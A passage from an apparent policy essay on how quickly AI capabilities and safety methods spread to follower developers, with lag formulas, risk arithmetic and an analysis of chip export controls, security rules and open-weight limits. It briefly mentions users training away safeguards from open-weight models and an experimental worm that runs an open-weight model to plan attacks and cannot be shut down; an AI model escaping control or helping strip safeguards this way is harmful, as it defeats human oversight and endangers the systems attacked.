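Yudkowsky also argues, more bleakly, that because know-how spreads, one company's restraint does not remove the danger. If the first company able to build an AI that could destroy civilisation decides not to, a company with somewhat less computing power will be able to build it later, and a much smaller one after that. The first company therefore has limited time to find a way to make such systems safe or to stop everyone else from building them.

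The lag formula from the comparison of computing budgets gives a rough idea of how long. If the computing needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold each year, and followers already know the methods, they will become able to build the system after these delays:

| Follower's computing power, compared with the leader's | Delay |
|---|---|
| A tenth | 15 months |
| A hundredth | 31 months |
| A thousandth | 46 months |

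If the followers also need six months to learn the methods, every delay is six months longer. The extra time helps, but most of the delay comes from the difference in computing power.

The number of developers matters as well as the date. If each developer that can build the system has a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 6 per cent with three developers, 18 per cent with ten and 87 per cent with a hundred. The 2 per cent is invented, and the calculation assumes that the developers' risks are independent, which they would not be if developers learned from each other's accidents. But the risk clearly rises as more developers become able to build the system.

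The argument's weak point is its assumption that a system stays equally dangerous however late it arrives. By the time a small laboratory can build it, the leaders will have much better systems, which defenders may be able to use. An AI that breaks into computers is less of a threat once better AIs have repaired the software it attacks, but one that helps someone design a deadly virus may still be a threat, because people remain vulnerable to infection. If Yudkowsky is right that the first such system could defeat any defence, later improvements would come too late.

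American and British agencies kept modern encryption methods secret until academic researchers rediscovered and published them in the late 1970s. Most home computers were too slow to use these methods comfortably until the early 1990s, but by the end of that decade the US government had largely lost control of the technology. This turned out well because encryption mostly protects people, but the same loss of control would have been a disaster if the technology had mostly helped attackers.

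Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, argues that societies should use the delay to prepare their defences. Suppose a leading model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and open models can do the same six months later. If defenders get the leading model first, an organisation that repairs its systems in four months is ready in time, but a hospital that needs a year will be exposed for six months. Work that takes several years, such as building vaccine factories, has to begin before the first dangerous model exists.

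Toner and Yudkowsky both expect capabilities to spread from the first developer to many others. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can build an adequate defence in the meantime, and the answer probably differs for hacking, biology and an AI that pursues its own aims. Toner also co-wrote *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), whose 18 authors came from opposing sides of the argument about open models. The paper reported that the conflict between the two sides was fading.

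### Does wider access make AI more dangerous or less?

Fast followers may release models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the protections that American companies add against bioweapons development and cyberattacks. This is plausible because some safeguards are filters that run alongside a model, and a rival that copies the model's answers does not receive the filters. In addition, a company that collects millions of answers about programming will collect few examples of the model refusing dangerous requests. But Anthropic gives no test results to support the claim, and it would benefit commercially from stricter rules against distillation.

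How a follower learned to build its model may also matter less than whether it then adds safeguards. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded harmlessness in the last stage of R1's training. A company that rediscovered every method without copying could still choose not to add any safeguards.

Open weights create a more lasting problem, because users can train away the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the file. Researchers have already built an experimental computer worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects and uses the model to plan attacks on other machines, so no company can shut the worm down by closing an account.

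On the other hand, wider access prevents a few companies or governments from controlling the technology. Krakovna (2016) notes in *Clopen AI* that many people justifiably fear concentrating the power to build a general AI and choose its values. How concentrated that power becomes may depend on what drives progress. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers feedback loops in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If the loop includes the design and manufacture of chips, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share the power. If it includes the rest of industry, China and the Gulf states would probably be heavily involved too. Know-how therefore affects the distribution of power most when better software alone drives progress, because a company with the best methods and enough chips would then need little from anyone else.

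Wider access also lets more people study the systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* links different kinds of openness to different benefits. Open weights help the technology spread, short standard documents about each model let outsiders audit it, and publicly funded projects could release everything, including the data, for scientific purposes. A government that wanted outside scrutiny without helping rivals could ask for the documents and leave the weights closed. But researchers with the weights can look for problems the developer missed, since the documents describe only what their writers thought worth checking.

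Yudkowsky's two futures lead to different priorities. If one project pulls ahead, the outcome depends almost entirely on how carefully it works, so outsiders should concentrate on making the leader careful. If many projects advance together, a single careful one still does some good, but it can't prevent harm from the careless ones. He thought people might be able to choose between these futures by giving a well-intentioned project enough money, chips and good researchers to stay ahead. That would be dangerous if they misjudged the project's intentions.

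### Does safety know-how spread as fast?

Nobody seems to have measured the lag for safety methods, though Epoch AI and others have measured it for capabilities. There are reasons to expect safety know-how to be easier to obtain but slower to come into use.

Companies have less reason to hide methods that make a model safer than methods that make it more capable. A developer gains little if its rival's model helps a terrorist, and an accident anywhere could bring strict rules for everyone. One safety method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became standard throughout the industry. But it also made chatbots much more pleasant to use, so its adoption is weak evidence about how methods that only improve safety will spread.

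Such safety methods usually take computing power or time. A monitoring system has to be run, for example, and a long test delays the release. A follower that is short of chips and trying to catch up has more reason than the leader to skip these methods, even if it has read all the relevant papers.

A model's release also gives rivals much weaker evidence that a safety method works than that a capability is possible. They can test a more capable model the day it comes out and see what their own models cannot do. But they cannot tell from its answers whether it would behave well in a situation nobody has tried, or whether the developer's tests would have caught a problem. Rivals therefore feel less pressure from customers to match the safety method. Some of the skill in safety work is probably tacit too, such as knowing when to distrust a reassuring test result.

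If a follower matches a capability after *c* months and adopts the matching safeguards after *s* months, its users have the capability without the safeguards for

max(0, *s* − *c*)

months. With a capability lag of 6 months and a safety lag of 15, that is 9 months. If the follower released a new model every six months, it would always be offering at least one capability it had not yet made safe. Slowing the spread of capabilities would shorten this period, and so would helping followers to adopt safety methods sooner. The second approach needs no secrecy, which is a good reason to take up Bostrom's suggestion of openness about safety measures. Some safety research also reveals how a leading model works, however, and a company might reasonably hold back those parts.

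Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what safety knowledge there was to spread. Hanson thought that if every project took the danger seriously, they would isolate their systems, test them and slow down when necessary. He therefore saw the main task as persuading the careless projects, perhaps with the help of prediction markets. Yudkowsky thought the problem needed mathematics that nobody had yet found, so even the most careful developers had no solution to share.

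### What each policy depends on

Governments can try to slow the spread of AI or prepare for it. Each of the main policies makes sense only if some things spread faster than others.

| Policy | What has to be true about the speed of spread | When it achieves little |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Know-how spreads quickly, but computing power does not | Better methods soon make up for the missing chips |
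| Security rules for developers | Secrets leak much sooner than rivals would rediscover them | Rivals would find the same methods within weeks |
| Limits on open weights | Few other developers can soon build and release an equal model | Someone outside the rules releases one |
| Defensive preparation | The capability will spread, but not before defenders are ready | The delay is shorter than the work |

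Export controls leave know-how alone and restrict the means to use it. If they halve a follower's computing power, they add

log 2 / log *k*

years to its lag, where *k* is the yearly fall in the computing needed for a given capability. That is about 8 months if *k* is 3, nearly 5 months if it is 6, and only 2 months if it is 60. Chip controls therefore buy less time when methods are improving quickly, provided that the followers learn the new methods too.

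Distillation can offset some of the effect of chip controls, since a follower that needs a third of the computing can do as well with a third of the chips. Anthropic says this is why quick progress in China does not show that the controls have failed, and that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. The first point is reasonable. The second is more convincing for long runs of reinforcement learning that use another model to set or grade the tasks than for simple fine-tuning, which needs little computing.

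Security rules help most with discoveries that a rival would struggle to make alone. If a method would leak after 2 months and the rival would otherwise need 10 months to find it, perfect security delays the rival by 8 months. Perfect security would have caused almost no delay for the raised cap on updates in R1's training, because another team worked it out within about two months. The strictest of RAND's security levels would take years to put in place, so a government has to decide whether it wants them before it knows which secrets it will need to protect.

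Limits on open weights slow the spread of finished models, which otherwise takes only as long as a download, but they do not stop anyone from learning to build one. Chinese companies now make the best open models, so American limits alone would change little unless an American company was about to release something better. Then they could keep a new capability out of general use for the four to eight months that open models usually need to catch up, but outside researchers would also lose access to the model for that time.

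Defensive preparation is the only one of the four that does not require slowing the spread, but it still takes time, and some of it must happen before a release. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only before AI begins to improve very rapidly, and suggests placing data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry in several democratic countries. Those measures would make it harder for one group to turn a short lead into permanent control, but they would do nothing against a hacker with an open model.

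Uncertainty about the speed of spread is a reason not to rely on a single policy. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes a RAND paper that recommends the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the next stage of AI will unfold. Repairing old software and improving the response to epidemics fit that advice, since both are worth doing whether a capability spreads in four months or four years. Chip controls that delay the spread by another five months are worth much more if somebody uses that time to finish the repairs.
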